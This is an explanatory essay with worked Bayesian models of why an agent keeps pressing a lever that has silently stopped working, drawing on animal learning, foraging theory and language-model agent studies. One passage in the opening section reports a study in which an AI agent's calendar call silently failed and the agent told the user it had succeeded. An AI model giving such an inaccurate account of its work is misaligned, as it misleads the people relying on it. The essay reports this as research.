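# When it is Bayes-optimal to keep acting after an action has stopped working

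## Action–outcome links, broken links and hidden states

In the study of learning and decision-making, persistence means continuing an action after its link to an outcome has broken. In the usual example, an agent (a rat, a person or a computer program) presses a lever and occasionally gets a food pellet. After a few hundred presses the mechanism fails, and the only sign is that the pellets stop coming. The agent keeps pressing, and an observer who knows about the fault wants to explain why.

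"Persistence" can refer to pressing out of habit or pressing based on an inference. If it is a habit, the sight of the lever or the long run of past presses triggers the next press, regardless of what the agent now expects it to produce. If it is based on an inference, the agent takes into account that pellets came irregularly even when the lever worked, so a few presses without a pellet are weak evidence that it has stopped working. An agent with good reason to believe the lever still works may then do best to keep pressing.

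Action–outcome links can also break in software. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on a calendar service that changed without notice. In these agents, a language model works through a task by calling external tools. In one run, the field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent had already scheduled one event successfully using "attendees", and it used that name again. The service accepted the request but stored an event with no participants, and the agent reported success to the user.

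### Measuring a link and breaking it

Psychologists call the link an action–outcome contingency. They measure it by comparing how often the outcome follows the action with how often it turns up anyway:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* (Morris, Cyrzon and colleagues, 2018), people tilted an on-screen vending machine left for one snack and right for another. When a tilt was well rewarded in training, it produced its snack with probability 0.2 in any one-second interval, and a second without a tilt produced nothing. ΔP, the probability of the snack given a tilt minus its probability given no tilt, was therefore 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. Later the machine also dropped one of the snacks with probability 0.2 in each second without a tilt. Tilting still produced that snack as often as before but no longer made it more likely, so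 its ΔP fell to 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

Healthy participants came to prefer the tilt whose snack was never delivered without an action. Participants with schizophrenia showed no such preference, although they had learned as well as the healthy group which tilt was more rewarding. All participants were told of a malfunction and asked which action still worked, whereas nobody is told when the silent lever stops working.

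Weakening a contingency, usually by delivering the outcome whether or not the agent acts, is contingency degradation. It is one of three ways to break a link. In extinction the outcome no longer follows the action at all, and does not come without it either. In omission, acting cancels a reward that waiting would have brought. With the vending-machine figures as a starting point, the cases look like this:

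| Procedure | Chance of reward after acting | Chance of reward without acting | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact link | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free outcomes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

ΔP is zero both in extinction and when outcomes are free, but the agent gets very different evidence in the two cases. In extinction, the food stops coming. When outcomes are free, the agent gets as much food as before and wastes only the effort of pressing. If it presses every second, it never learns whether food would have come without a press.

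Papers do not always use these terms as the table defines them. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use "contingency degradation" for a test in which responding earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned them with probability 0.9. With a ΔP of −0.3, this test is closer to omission. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses the same term for a simulated lever that never yields a reward while the alternative, "leisure", always yields 0.1. Under the table's definitions, this is extinction.

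An experimenter can also omit the link between action and reward from the start while keeping the rewards equal. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), twin copies of a language model received the same rewards in each episode, but only one twin's answers determined them. Across eight pairs, the copies in control answered "10" in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, and their twins did so in 634. The results show that two learners can diverge widely on identical rewards, but they don't isolate the effect of the missing link, because answers also carried penalties that both twins could learn to avoid.

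### Two criteria of goal-directed action

According to Morris and colleagues, an action is goal-directed when it is guided by a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action will cause it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of the field, defines goal-directed behaviour by two tests, one for each. Contingency degradation tests the belief. A rat that has learned to press for pellets starts getting the same pellets without having to press, and it presses less if it was pressing because pressing brought pellets. Outcome devaluation tests the desire. The experimenter makes the outcome less valuable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and then checks without feedback whether the action declines.

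The lack of feedback during the test matters because even an agent that never thought about outcomes could otherwise learn afresh from each disappointing one. Morris and colleagues devalued one snack by showing participants a film of it crawling with cockroaches. In the first 30 seconds of testing, when no snacks appeared, healthy participants made 67% of their responses for the other snack, while participants with schizophrenia split theirs evenly. Once snacks appeared again, the share rose to 79% in healthy participants and 67% in patients. The patients could therefore learn from results, but they had failed to combine the film with what they knew about which action earned which snack.

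A habit is an action triggered by the situation or by its own past repetition, rather than by a current estimate of its outcome. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) describe habits as slowly learned stimulus–response associations that are insensitive to sudden devaluation of the outcome or degradation of the action–outcome link. They found that choosing an option more often in training strengthened the later habit. Something similar happens in small language-model agents. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that the record of a failed tool call made the agent more likely to write the same call again. The wording of the failed call caused this increase; the models had not misread the error message.

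It would be natural to conclude that whoever fails the two tests is acting from habit. That is too quick, because each test presupposes that the change has registered. Molinero and colleagues make the point about contingency. In their three experiments most people cut back when responding became counterproductive, but some carried on, and those who carried on tended to rate their responses as still effective. A person who thinks the response is a good way to get the reward will keep responding, and the researchers count such responses as goal-directed. (The correlation leaves the direction of cause open. Somebody who responds constantly hardly ever samples the 0.9 chance that comes with waiting, so the responding may also protect the belief.)

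Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found a similar weakness in tests that change an outcome's value: people looked more habitual when the devaluation had not worked well on them. Testing artificial agents does not easily solve this problem. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, sketch a devaluation experiment for an artificial agent, but warn that the task is simple enough to solve in many ways, so behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanation.

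### Why persistence looks like a goal

For artificial agents, a third possible interpretation is that the agent has come to value pressing for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) illustrate the ambiguity with an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, which is consistent with two explanations. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case eating them is a terminal goal (an end in itself), or she may dislike them but want to be healthy, in which case eating them is an instrumental goal (a means to health).

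Confusing the two can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. In a toy problem that Marklund and colleagues analyse, an agent must pass through an intermediate state, where its reward is −1, to collect a large reward M. It then waits a long time in a state with zero reward. Suppose a designer mistakenly attaches a reward of M/20 to the intermediate state. If M is large and the wait is long, the agent maximises the mistaken reward by staying in the intermediate state for ever. Its true average reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

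Trained agents sometimes behave as if a means had become an end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected as many keys as possible. Whether an agent's behaviour reveals such a goal depends on the maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing only chests behaves nearly the same as one pursuing both chests and keys, while with 10 keys and 3 chests the two mostly behave differently.

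The example most similar to the broken lever is Monster Gridworld, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. Shields protect it but earn no points. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on longer episodes, which had experienced a world without monsters, did not keep collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

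The agent in that experiment can see the whole grid. It may never have learned what to do in a world without monsters, but it could see that there were none, so uncertainty about the state of the world cannot explain why it kept collecting shields. Such uncertainty could explain why an agent keeps pressing a lever that has silently failed. Even an agent that cares only about pellets will keep pressing if it does not know the lever has stopped working. Persistence is therefore much weaker evidence about the agent's values in the lever case than in the grid experiment.

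### Hidden states and beliefs

The inference reading concerns an agent that cannot see whether its lever works. Decision theorists start from the simpler case in which it can. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action takes the world from one state to another, and the rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's value as the expected discounted return, which is the sum of future rewards averaged over chance, with later rewards counting for less. When the agent can see whether the lever works, the best policy is simply to press it until it breaks.

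In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the state directly. It receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state and on the agent's action. For the lever, the hidden states are intact and broken, and the observations are pellet and no pellet. Suppose a press yields a pellet with probability 0.2 if the lever is intact and never if it is broken. The agent does not have to store its whole history of presses and pellets. It can instead keep a belief state, which is its probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has done and observed. Here the belief state is a single number, b, the probability that the lever is intact.

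Bayes' rule gives the new b after each observation. Multiply the probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. Suppose b is 0.95 and a press brings no pellet:

- intact: 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76
- broken: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- new b: 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

One empty press has lowered the agent's confidence that the lever is intact by about one percentage point. If an intact lever delivered a reward on every press, the first line would be 0.95 × 0 = 0, and one empty press would have shown that the lever was broken. If the lever can also break between presses, with a probability per step called the hazard rate, the agent lowers b a little further at each step to account for this.

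A policy for a POMDP assigns actions to beliefs, and the best policy may include actions that are useful mainly for what they reveal. Pressing the lever earns pellets if the lever is intact, but it is also the only way to find out whether the lever is intact, so an agent that stops pressing gets no more evidence.

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected return given a stated prior (the belief held before the evidence comes in), model of the world, and set of rewards and penalties. Changing any of these may change which policy is optimal. A Bayes-optimal policy can rest on an inaccurate prior, and the agent need not do any Bayesian calculations as long as its actions match the ones they would produce.

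In some of the tasks studied by Xu and colleagues, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. Agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience of the tool, 100% with experience of the current version, and 23% with experience of an outdated one. Suppose an agent must either trust its experience or act as a novice would, and let q be its probability that the tool has not changed. Trusting experience succeeds with probability q + 0.23(1 − q), which is more than 0.63 once q exceeds about 0.52. An agent with a q of 0.9 should therefore repeat its old call, even though it will usually fail if the tool has changed. The agent could also read back what the service had stored. This worked but took more than twice as many model calls, so whether to check depends on how much the extra calls matter compared with a failed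 task.

### The argument for persisting

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The break is unobserved. Apart from the outcomes of its own actions, the agent gets no sign that the link has gone.
2. Failures also occur while the link is intact, so a single failure does not prove a break.
3. The agent's prior favours an intact link.
4. Stopping early has a cost. If the link still holds, an agent that stops gives up rewards worth more than the effort of earning them.
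5. Therefore the policy with the highest expected return continues the action for some time after the link has broken.

Premise 1 is almost enough by itself to establish a small part of the conclusion. A policy can respond only to what the agent has observed, and just after a silent break the agent has observed the same things as if nothing had happened, so if it was about to press, it still presses. The other premises are needed to justify pressing after the first failure. Counting only the immediate return, one more press is worth making as long as b × 0.2 × (value of a pellet) is greater than the effort of a press. If a pellet is worth the effort of ten presses, that holds for any b above 0.5, and the agent in the example still had a b of 0.94. How long the agent should keep pressing depends on the numbers, and the premises have to hold by a sufficient margin. If the prior is only moderately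 strong and the lever is heavy, the best policy may be to quit at the first empty press.

The argument does not cover cases that fail one of its premises. Monster Gridworld fails premise 1. The calendar case also fails it, because the agent's current tool definition listed "guests". Xu and colleagues found that even when the current definition showed the change, as in tasks of this kind, agents with out-of-date experience had a success rate of only 49%.

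In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) changed which of several equivalent groups of tools was reliable without telling the agents, who could still see whether their calls succeeded. When the reliable group was one that had never worked before, deepseek-v4-pro failed to use it in about a third of its turns. An instruction to reuse whatever had last succeeded and to switch after a failure brought that rate to zero for deepseek-v4-pro and gpt-5.5, but two other models still missed the reliable group in about half of their turns. The rates are consistent with the instruction either correcting a belief about how much a failure means or overriding a routine.

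Whether an inferring agent ever has to stop acting depends on how much effort acting takes. Molinero and colleagues point out that when responding takes no effort, a high rate of responding remains the best strategy as long as ΔP is above zero, however far it has fallen. By the same reasoning, an agent that can press a lever without effort, and has nothing better to do, loses nothing by continuing while there is any chance that the lever works. If each press takes effort and broken levers stay broken, the agent should eventually stop, because each unrewarded press multiplies the odds that the lever is intact by 0.8, and at some point the expected reward from a press is worth less than the effort.

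## When stopping becomes optimal: a worked model

How many unrewarded presses an agent should make before stopping depends on how often a working lever gives a reward, how likely the lever is to break, and how much effort a press takes. A model with one number for each of these is enough to calculate the answer.

### The update rule

The lever starts intact. Before each press it breaks with probability h, the hazard rate, and a broken lever stays broken. A press on an intact lever yields a reward of 1 with probability p, a press on a broken lever yields none, and every press subtracts c from the reward. The agent knows p, h and c (real agents usually have to learn them), but it never sees whether the lever is broken.

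Odds are easier to work with here than probabilities. Let O be the probability that the lever is broken divided by b, the probability that it is intact. O = 1 then means even odds, and b = 1/(1 + O). A failed press changes O in two steps:

1. The lever may have broken just before the press. A share h of the probability of "intact" moves over to "broken", which turns the odds into (O + h)/(1 − h).
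2. The press pays nothing. The probability of this is 1 if the lever is broken and 1 − p if it is intact, so Bayes' rule divides the odds by 1 − p.

Putting the steps together gives the new odds after a failure:

O′ = (O + h) / ((1 − h)(1 − p))

A reward resets O to 0, because a broken lever never gives one. Earlier failures then stop mattering, and ten rewards in a row leave the agent no more certain than one. Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, derived the same rule for a task in which mice and people look for rewards at two sites, only one of which is active at a time. In their version, the odds also invert when the subject changes sites.

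Take h = 0.01 and c = 0.02, and start with a fairly reliable lever, p = 0.9. The denominator is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. After one failure O is 0.01/0.099 = 0.101, after two it is 0.111/0.099 = 1.12, and so on:

| Failures since last reward | O | Probability broken | Expected reward from next press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 9% | 0.809 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 53% | 0.420 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 92% | 0.072 |
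| 4 | 116 | 99.1% | 0.0076 |
| 5 | 1,167 | 99.91% | 0.00076 |
| 6 | 11,789 | 99.99% | 0.00008 |

The last column is (1 − h)p/(1 + O), the chance that the lever is still intact at the next press and pays. After two failures, the lever is more likely to be broken than intact.

For a lever that pays only one press in ten, the table would be long, so it helps to add up the steps. Write ρ for 1/((1 − h)(1 − p)). Each failure turns O into ρ(O + h), and after n failures in a row

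O = h(ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ) = hρ(ρⁿ − 1)/(ρ − 1)

(Vertechi and colleagues print the closed form without the ρ in front, though their recursion implies it.) With p = 0.1 and h = 0.01, ρ is 1/0.891 ≈ 1.122, and O is 0.0917 × (ρⁿ − 1). O passes 1 when ρⁿ passes 11.9, which requires n to be greater than ln 11.9 / ln ρ = 2.477/0.1154 ≈ 21.5, so "broken" becomes the more likely state after 22 failures. Even a working lever of this kind has about a one in ten chance of failing 22 times in a row.

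If the hazard is 0.001, the same calculation gives n > 43.5, or 44 failures. Making breaks ten times rarer only doubles the number of failures required, because the odds grow exponentially with the number of failures but only in proportion to the hazard.

### Three stopping points

It is tempting to think that the agent should stop once the lever is more likely broken than not. But a press costs 0.02 and may bring in 1, so it can be a good bet at much worse than even odds. An agent that looks only at the next press should make it as long as

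(1 − h)p/(1 + O) > c, which is the same as O < (1 − h)p/c − 1

For p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.891/0.02 − 1 = 43.6. O rises from 11.4 to 116 at the fourth failure, so the agent stops after four failures. For p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.099/0.02 − 1 = 3.95. O is 3.59 after 32 failures and 4.04 after 33, so the agent stops after 33, when there is still a 20% chance that the lever works.

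This agent is too quick to give up, because it leaves out what it would do after a success. A reward would show that the lever is intact, and an intact lever is worth pressing many more times. The Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation by the best action available in it and the value of the situations that may follow, takes this into account. Let V(O) be the expected total of future rewards minus costs when the odds are O, and let q be the chance that the next press pays, (1 − h)p/(1 + O). Then

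V(O) = max{ 0, −c + q(1 + V(0)) + (1 − q)V(O′) }

The 0 is the value of stopping for good. The other term is the value of pressing. The agent loses c, then either gains 1 and returns to O = 0 or moves to the higher odds O′. Later rewards don't need discounting because the lever eventually breaks, so the total is finite.

During a run of failures, O only rises and q only falls. If a press is not worth making now, it will not be worth making after another failure either, so at the stopping point V(O′) is 0. The agent should therefore press as long as

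q × (1 + V(0)) > c

Compared with the agent that looks only one press ahead, the prize has grown from 1 to 1 + V(0).

To find V(0), consider an agent that has just had a reward and will stop after N failures in a row. Let R be the chance that it gets another reward before stopping, and T the expected number of presses until either the reward or the Nth failure. Then V(0) = R(1 + V(0)) − cT, which gives

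V(0) = (R − cT)/(1 − R)

Let f = (1 − h)(1 − p) be the chance that an intact lever survives a press and yields nothing. Then R = (1 − h)p(1 − f^N)/(1 − f) and T = (hN + R)/(1 − f). For p = 0.1 and N = 53, R is 0.9063 and T is 13.18, so V(0) = (0.9063 − 0.2635)/0.0937 ≈ 6.86.

This N is consistent with the stopping rule. After 52 failures q is 0.00261, and 0.00261 × 7.86 = 0.0205, just above the cost of a press. After 53 failures the product is 0.0183, and the agent should stop. For p = 0.9 the same method gives V(0) = 87.0 and N = 6. The product is 0.067 after five failures and 0.007 after six.

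Putting other values of N into the formula for V(0) shows how much an agent loses by stopping early:

| The agent stops when | Failures, p = 0.9 | V(0) | Failures, p = 0.1 | V(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "broken" is the likelier state | 2 | 46.0 | 22 | 3.93 |
| the next press does not pay for itself | 4 | 86.3 | 33 | 5.94 |
| no further pressing is worthwhile | 6 | 87.0 | 53 | 6.86 |

Stopping at even odds loses nearly half of the achievable return in both cases. With the reliable lever, the agent that looks one press ahead does almost as well as the far-sighted one, because a few failures are enough to show that the lever has stopped working. With the unreliable lever, the one-press agent loses 13%.

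The value of another try is mostly the value of what the agent might learn from it. After 52 failures with p = 0.1, the next press brings in 0.0026 on average and costs 0.02. By itself it is a very bad bet. About seven-eighths of its expected benefit comes from the small chance of discovering that the lever works after all, and then going on to use it. (The success does not mend the lever. If the lever is intact, it is intact either way, but without a success the agent would have walked away from it.)

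If the lever breaks right after a reward, an observer who knows about the fault will see this agent press the broken lever 53 times. The agent loses 1.06 in total, slightly more than the value of one reward.

Conservation managers face a similar problem when nobody has seen a threatened species for a long time. *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, 2008) treats it as a POMDP, using the Sumatran tiger as its case. The hidden states are "extant" and "extinct". The review *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* lists the possible actions as managing the habitat, surveying and doing nothing. Managing the habitat can be optimal even when the managers aren't sure that any tigers are left. Under the best policy, they move the money to surveys if the tigers remain unseen, and then to other conservation work if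 the surveys find nothing. Managers are more likely to go on without a survey when the species is more valuable relative to the cost of management. Unlike the lever-presser, they can gather information separately from protecting the species, by surveying.

*Optimal allocation of conservation resources to species that may be extinct* reports that for the mountain pygmy-possum it was optimal to carry out as many as 66 surveys without a sighting before declaring the species extinct. For the ivory-billed woodpecker, the answer depended on whether some controversial recent sightings, which play the same role here as rewards from the lever, were real. The latest optimal date for declaring extinction was 1965 if those sightings were excluded, but if they were accepted it was optimal to continue monitoring and managing until as late as 2032.

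### Removing the premises

The model also shows what happens when each premise of the argument for persisting fails.

An agent that can see the lever break stops at once. With h = 0.01, it gets an average of 99 presses from an intact lever. With p = 0.1, each press is worth 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, for a total of 7.92. An agent that cannot see the break gets 6.86, which is 1.06 less. With p = 0.9, the two values are 87.1 and 87.0, so seeing the break makes almost no difference.

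If an intact lever always pays, one failure is proof of a break, and the agent never makes more than one useless press.

The agent's initial belief matters less than one might expect. It affects O only until the first reward, which resets O to 0 whatever the agent believed at the start. From then on, the reason to think the lever intact lies in the low hazard. The table below keeps p at 0.1 and changes the hazard or the cost:

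| h | c | Failures to even odds | Failures until next press does not pay | Failures until far-sighted agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 22 | 33 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 22 | 22 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 22 | 7 | 10 |

A high hazard shortens persistence in two ways. The agent suspects sooner that the lever has broken, and it has less to gain from finding out that the lever works, because the lever will soon break anyway. With h = 0.5, V(0) is only 0.04, so the far-sighted agent expects almost no future gain and stops at the same point as the agent that considers only the next press.

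Raising the cost doesn't change the agent's beliefs, only how it should act on them. At c = 0.09, the far-sighted agent quits after ten failures, when it is still 83% sure that the lever works. At c = 0.099 or more, it should never press. So an observer can't infer an agent's belief from when it stops. An agent may quit early because the lever is barely worth pressing, even though it is fairly confident that the lever works. If the cost is low, an agent may press 50 times and be nearly certain by then that the lever no longer works.

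If the agent could spend each step on something else worth g, the effective cost of each press rises from c to c + g. For the lever with c = 0.02, the agent stops after 53 failures if it has no alternative, after 38 if the alternative is worth 0.03 per step, and after 10 if it is worth 0.07.

### A lever that repairs itself

So far, a broken lever has stayed broken, so an agent that stopped had no reason to start again. Now suppose a broken lever starts working again with probability r per step, and that breaks and repairs happen whether or not the agent presses. We set p = 1, so that a failed press proves the lever is broken at that moment. This separates the effect of repair from the effect of unreliable rewards.

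The proof goes out of date. M steps after a failed press, with no presses in between, the probability that the lever is intact has risen to

m = r/(r + h) × (1 − (1 − r − h)^M)

The agent has observed nothing in the meantime, so its confidence recovers only because a repair may have occurred. With h = 0.01 and r = 0.001, m is 0.001 after one step and 0.0068 after seven, and it levels off at 1/11, or about 0.09.

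Suppose the agent checks with one press every M steps until a check succeeds, and then presses at every step until the next failure. A successful check brings 1 and opens a run that yields 99 more rewards on average before a press fails. Finding an intact lever takes 1/m checks on average, which are spread over M/m steps. With c = 0.02, the average return per step is therefore

(100 − 0.02 × (100 + 1/m)) / (100 + M/m)

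Pressing at every step (M = 1) gives a long-run average of 0.071. Checking every seventh step gives 0.084, the best the agent can do with a fixed interval. An agent that never checks gets nothing after the first break, so its long-run average is zero.

Each of these checks costs 0.02 and returns 0.0068 on average, so it loses money on its own. It is still worthwhile because the agent could otherwise leave a working lever idle for a long time. An agent that waited until a check's expected return covered its cost would press only every 23rd step and would average 0.079.

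The best interval between checks grows roughly with the square root of the time between repairs, because a longer interval means fewer checks but leaves each repaired lever idle for longer. If repairs are ten times rarer, at r = 0.0001, the agent should check every 22 steps, about a third as often. These figures assume unlimited time. Near the end of its life, or of the experiment, the agent should stop checking, because it could no longer make much use of a repaired lever.

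Psychologists study a related problem with "restless bandits", choice tasks in which the chance of reward from each option drifts over time. In one experiment from *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026), people drew cards from two decks in which the proportion of winning cards kept changing. They could find out whether an abandoned deck had improved only by drawing from it. They changed decks on about 20% of trials, and after a losing card they stayed with the same deck more often than not.

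Their decisions to switch depended on the value of the current deck and hardly at all on the value of the other one. The rule for the lever has the same form, because the agent stays until its estimate falls below a threshold. A threshold is optimal for the lever because the alternative never changes. In Zid and colleagues' simulations of the card task, however, agents that compared the two decks earned more than agents that used a threshold.

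### Leaving a food patch

Behavioural ecologists have studied the stopping problem since the 1970s by asking when an animal should leave one patch of food for another. The best-known result is Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976. An animal finds food more slowly as it depletes a patch. To maximise its long-run rate of intake, it should leave when its current rate falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

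The lever becomes a patch if the agent can walk to a fresh, intact one. Suppose the walk takes ten steps and no effort, with p = 0.1, h = 0.01 and c = 0.02 as before. An agent that leaves after 22 failures earns 3.93 per lever in about 59 presses. Including the walk, it averages 3.93/69.3 = 0.057 per step, the highest average available. If the walk takes 100 steps, the agent should accept 38 failures before leaving. If there is no other lever, it should accept 53, as in the single-lever case. Vertechi and colleagues found the same effect of travel time in mice, which tolerated more failures before crossing between two sites when a barrier was placed between them.

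The marginal value theorem does not strictly apply when rewards come at random, because there is no smoothly falling rate to observe. Vertechi and colleagues reach the same conclusion. We could instead use the expected return from the next press as the current rate. An agent that left when this return fell to its own long-run average would leave after 14 failures and earn 0.053 per step, about 6% less than the agent that waits for 22.

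The rescued rule fails for the same reason as the agent that looked only one press ahead. After 14 failures, the next press has an expected net return of 0.052, which is below average. But if the agent stays and follows the best policy, the rest of its visit will bring in 0.061 per step, which is above average. The difference comes from the visits in which a reward turns up and the agent keeps pressing a lever it now knows to be intact.

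Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, states the correct rule. A forager should stay if some plan for the rest of the visit has an expected gain that, divided by its expected time, exceeds the best long-run rate. It may therefore stay in a patch that seems poor to learn how good the patch is. To find the best plan, Green guesses the long-run rate and works backwards from the end of the patch, deciding at each point whether going on would beat the guess. The calculation also gives the rate the resulting plan would achieve. Green credits the underlying model to Allan Oaten, who built it in 1977 to challenge Charnov's claim that the theorem could easily be extended to random rewards.

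Olsson and Brown (2006), in *The foraging benefits of information and the penalty of ignorance*, explain that whether a forager should leave at a fixed expected rate depends on how the food is spread over the patches. If prey are scattered at random, independently of one another, finding one is no evidence about how many are left, and the fixed rate is still optimal. If prey are clumped, so that most patches hold little and a few hold a lot, a find makes it more likely that the patch is a rich one. In one of Green's examples, a patch consists of many small sites, each with or without a prey item, and every proportion of occupied sites is equally likely in advance. After searching t sites and finding x items, the forager should give the next site a probability of (x + 1)/(t + 2) of holding prey. This probability is 1/2 before the search, and becomes 2/3 if the first site holds prey or 1/3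 if it is empty.

The lever is an extreme case of clumping, since an intact one may deliver many more rewards and a broken one will deliver none. Olsson and Brown call the part of the return that the fixed-rate rule leaves out the "foraging benefit of information". It is the difference, at the moment of leaving, between the average rate the forager could expect from the rest of its visit and its expected rate right now. For the lever with a ten-step walk, these rates are about 0.056 and 0.028, so half of the rate the agent could expect from staying comes from what it might still learn.

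Even an ideal forager will appear to misjudge its patches. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, analysed patches that yield food at different rates. In the simplest version, there are two types of patch, and eating does not deplete them. If the rich type yields two items per unit of time and the poor type one, each item found doubles the odds that the patch is rich, and each unit of time that passes divides them by e (about 2.7). Unlike in the lever example, a find isn't conclusive, because poor patches also contain food. The forager leaves when the odds fall below a threshold. This threshold is lower when travel takes longer, so a forager far from the next patch should be more certain that its current patch is poor before it leaves.

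When eating does deplete the patches, Kilpatrick and colleagues found that their ideal forager tends to stay longer in poor patches and leave rich ones earlier than the marginal value theorem prescribes. The theorem assumes knowledge that the forager doesn't have. A poor patch that happens to yield well at first looks like a rich one, and the forager needs time to find out otherwise. The earlier, longer version of the work, *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2020), adds an environment that never refills. There, a forager that wants to clear the whole area as fast as possible should aim to empty each patch before moving on.

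The theorem remains a good guide when there is little uncertainty. In *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* (Webb, Steffan and colleagues, 2025), mice ran between two ports whose supply of sugar water dwindled during each visit. When the rewards came at fairly regular times, the mice stayed longer at a port if the supply ran down more slowly or the track was longer, as the theorem predicts. When the timing was highly variable, the best explanation of their behaviour was a model in which the mouse estimates the state of the environment by Bayesian updating and also revises its prior as it goes.

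## Expecting the world to be stable, and what extinction experiments show

The agent in the worked model knew how often an intact lever produces a reward. An animal has to learn this rate from experience, and how it should use that experience depends on whether the rate can change. An agent that rules out change may press a broken lever thousands of times, while one that allows for even very rare breaks stops after about a hundred unrewarded presses.

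### A fixed payoff rate and a changing one

In *Sequential effects*, Yu and Cohen compared two ways of predicting a series of yes-or-no events. In their Fixed Belief Model, the observer thinks the probability of a "yes" is unknown but constant. In their Dynamic Belief Model, the observer thinks this probability stays the same from one event to the next with probability α, the stability parameter, and otherwise jumps, without any signal, to a new value drawn at random. For the lever, a "yes" is a reward and its probability is the payoff rate, γ.

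An agent with fixed beliefs starts with a beta distribution over γ. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and setting both to 1 makes every payoff rate equally likely. After r rewards in t presses, Bayes' rule gives each value of γ a weight proportional to

γ^(r + a − 1) × (1 − γ)^(t − r + b − 1)

(Yu and Cohen mistakenly print + 1 instead of − 1 in both exponents.) The chance of a reward on the next press is the mean of this distribution, (r + a)/(t + a + b).

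Suppose the lever has produced a reward on 100 of 1,000 presses and then breaks. With a = b = 1, the agent expects the next press to produce a reward with probability 101/1,002, or about 0.101. Each failure adds 1 to the denominator, so after k failures the probability is 101/(1,002 + k). At the worked model's cost of 0.02 per press, the next press stops being worth making when this probability falls to 0.02, which takes 4,048 failures. An agent that also valued what it might learn would continue longer.

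With p = 0.1, the agent in the worked model, which expects the lever to break sooner or later, gives up much earlier:

| What the agent expects | Failures until the next press does not pay |
|---|---|
| The payoff rate never changes | 4,048 |
| A break once in 100,000 presses | 101 |
| A break once in 1,000 presses | 57 |
| A break once in 100 presses | 33 |

Making breaks a thousand times rarer only triples the number of failures before the agent stops, but ruling them out multiplies it by another 40. The fixed-belief agent uses only the totals, so it doesn't matter that these failures all came at the end. After 4,048 of them, it has concluded that the lever always rewarded about one press in fifty, and that all 100 rewards happened to fall within the first 1,000 of 5,048 presses. The chance of that is below 1 in 10^70. The agent accepts this coincidence because its prior gave a change in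 the rate zero probability, which no evidence can raise.

An agent with dynamic beliefs updates in two steps:

1. Before a press, it allows for a jump. Its belief about γ becomes α × (its belief after the last press) + (1 − α) × (the distribution that new rates come from).
2. After the press, it applies Bayes' rule, with γ as the probability of a reward and 1 − γ as that of a failure.

If α = 0.77 and new rates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both agents initially expect a reward with probability 0.5. After two failures, this probability falls to 0.25 for the fixed-belief agent but only to 0.32 for the dynamic agent, which allows that the rate may have jumped.

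The lever in the worked model can only break, whereas a rate that jumps can also go up. However many failures the dynamic agent sees, its estimate stays above (1 − α)/2, the share contributed by a possible jump. With α = 0.77 this floor is 0.115, so at a cost of 0.02 the agent should never stop pressing. The same is true of any agent that expects such a jump more often than once in 25 presses. Whether expecting change shortens persistence therefore depends on whether the agent expects only changes for the worse or changes in either direction.

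### Leaky averages and where they come from

Keeping track of a whole distribution is a lot of work. Yu and Cohen showed that a much simpler rule comes close to the dynamic update:

next estimate ≈ (1 − α)/2 + (α/3) × (latest outcome) + (2α/3) × (latest estimate)

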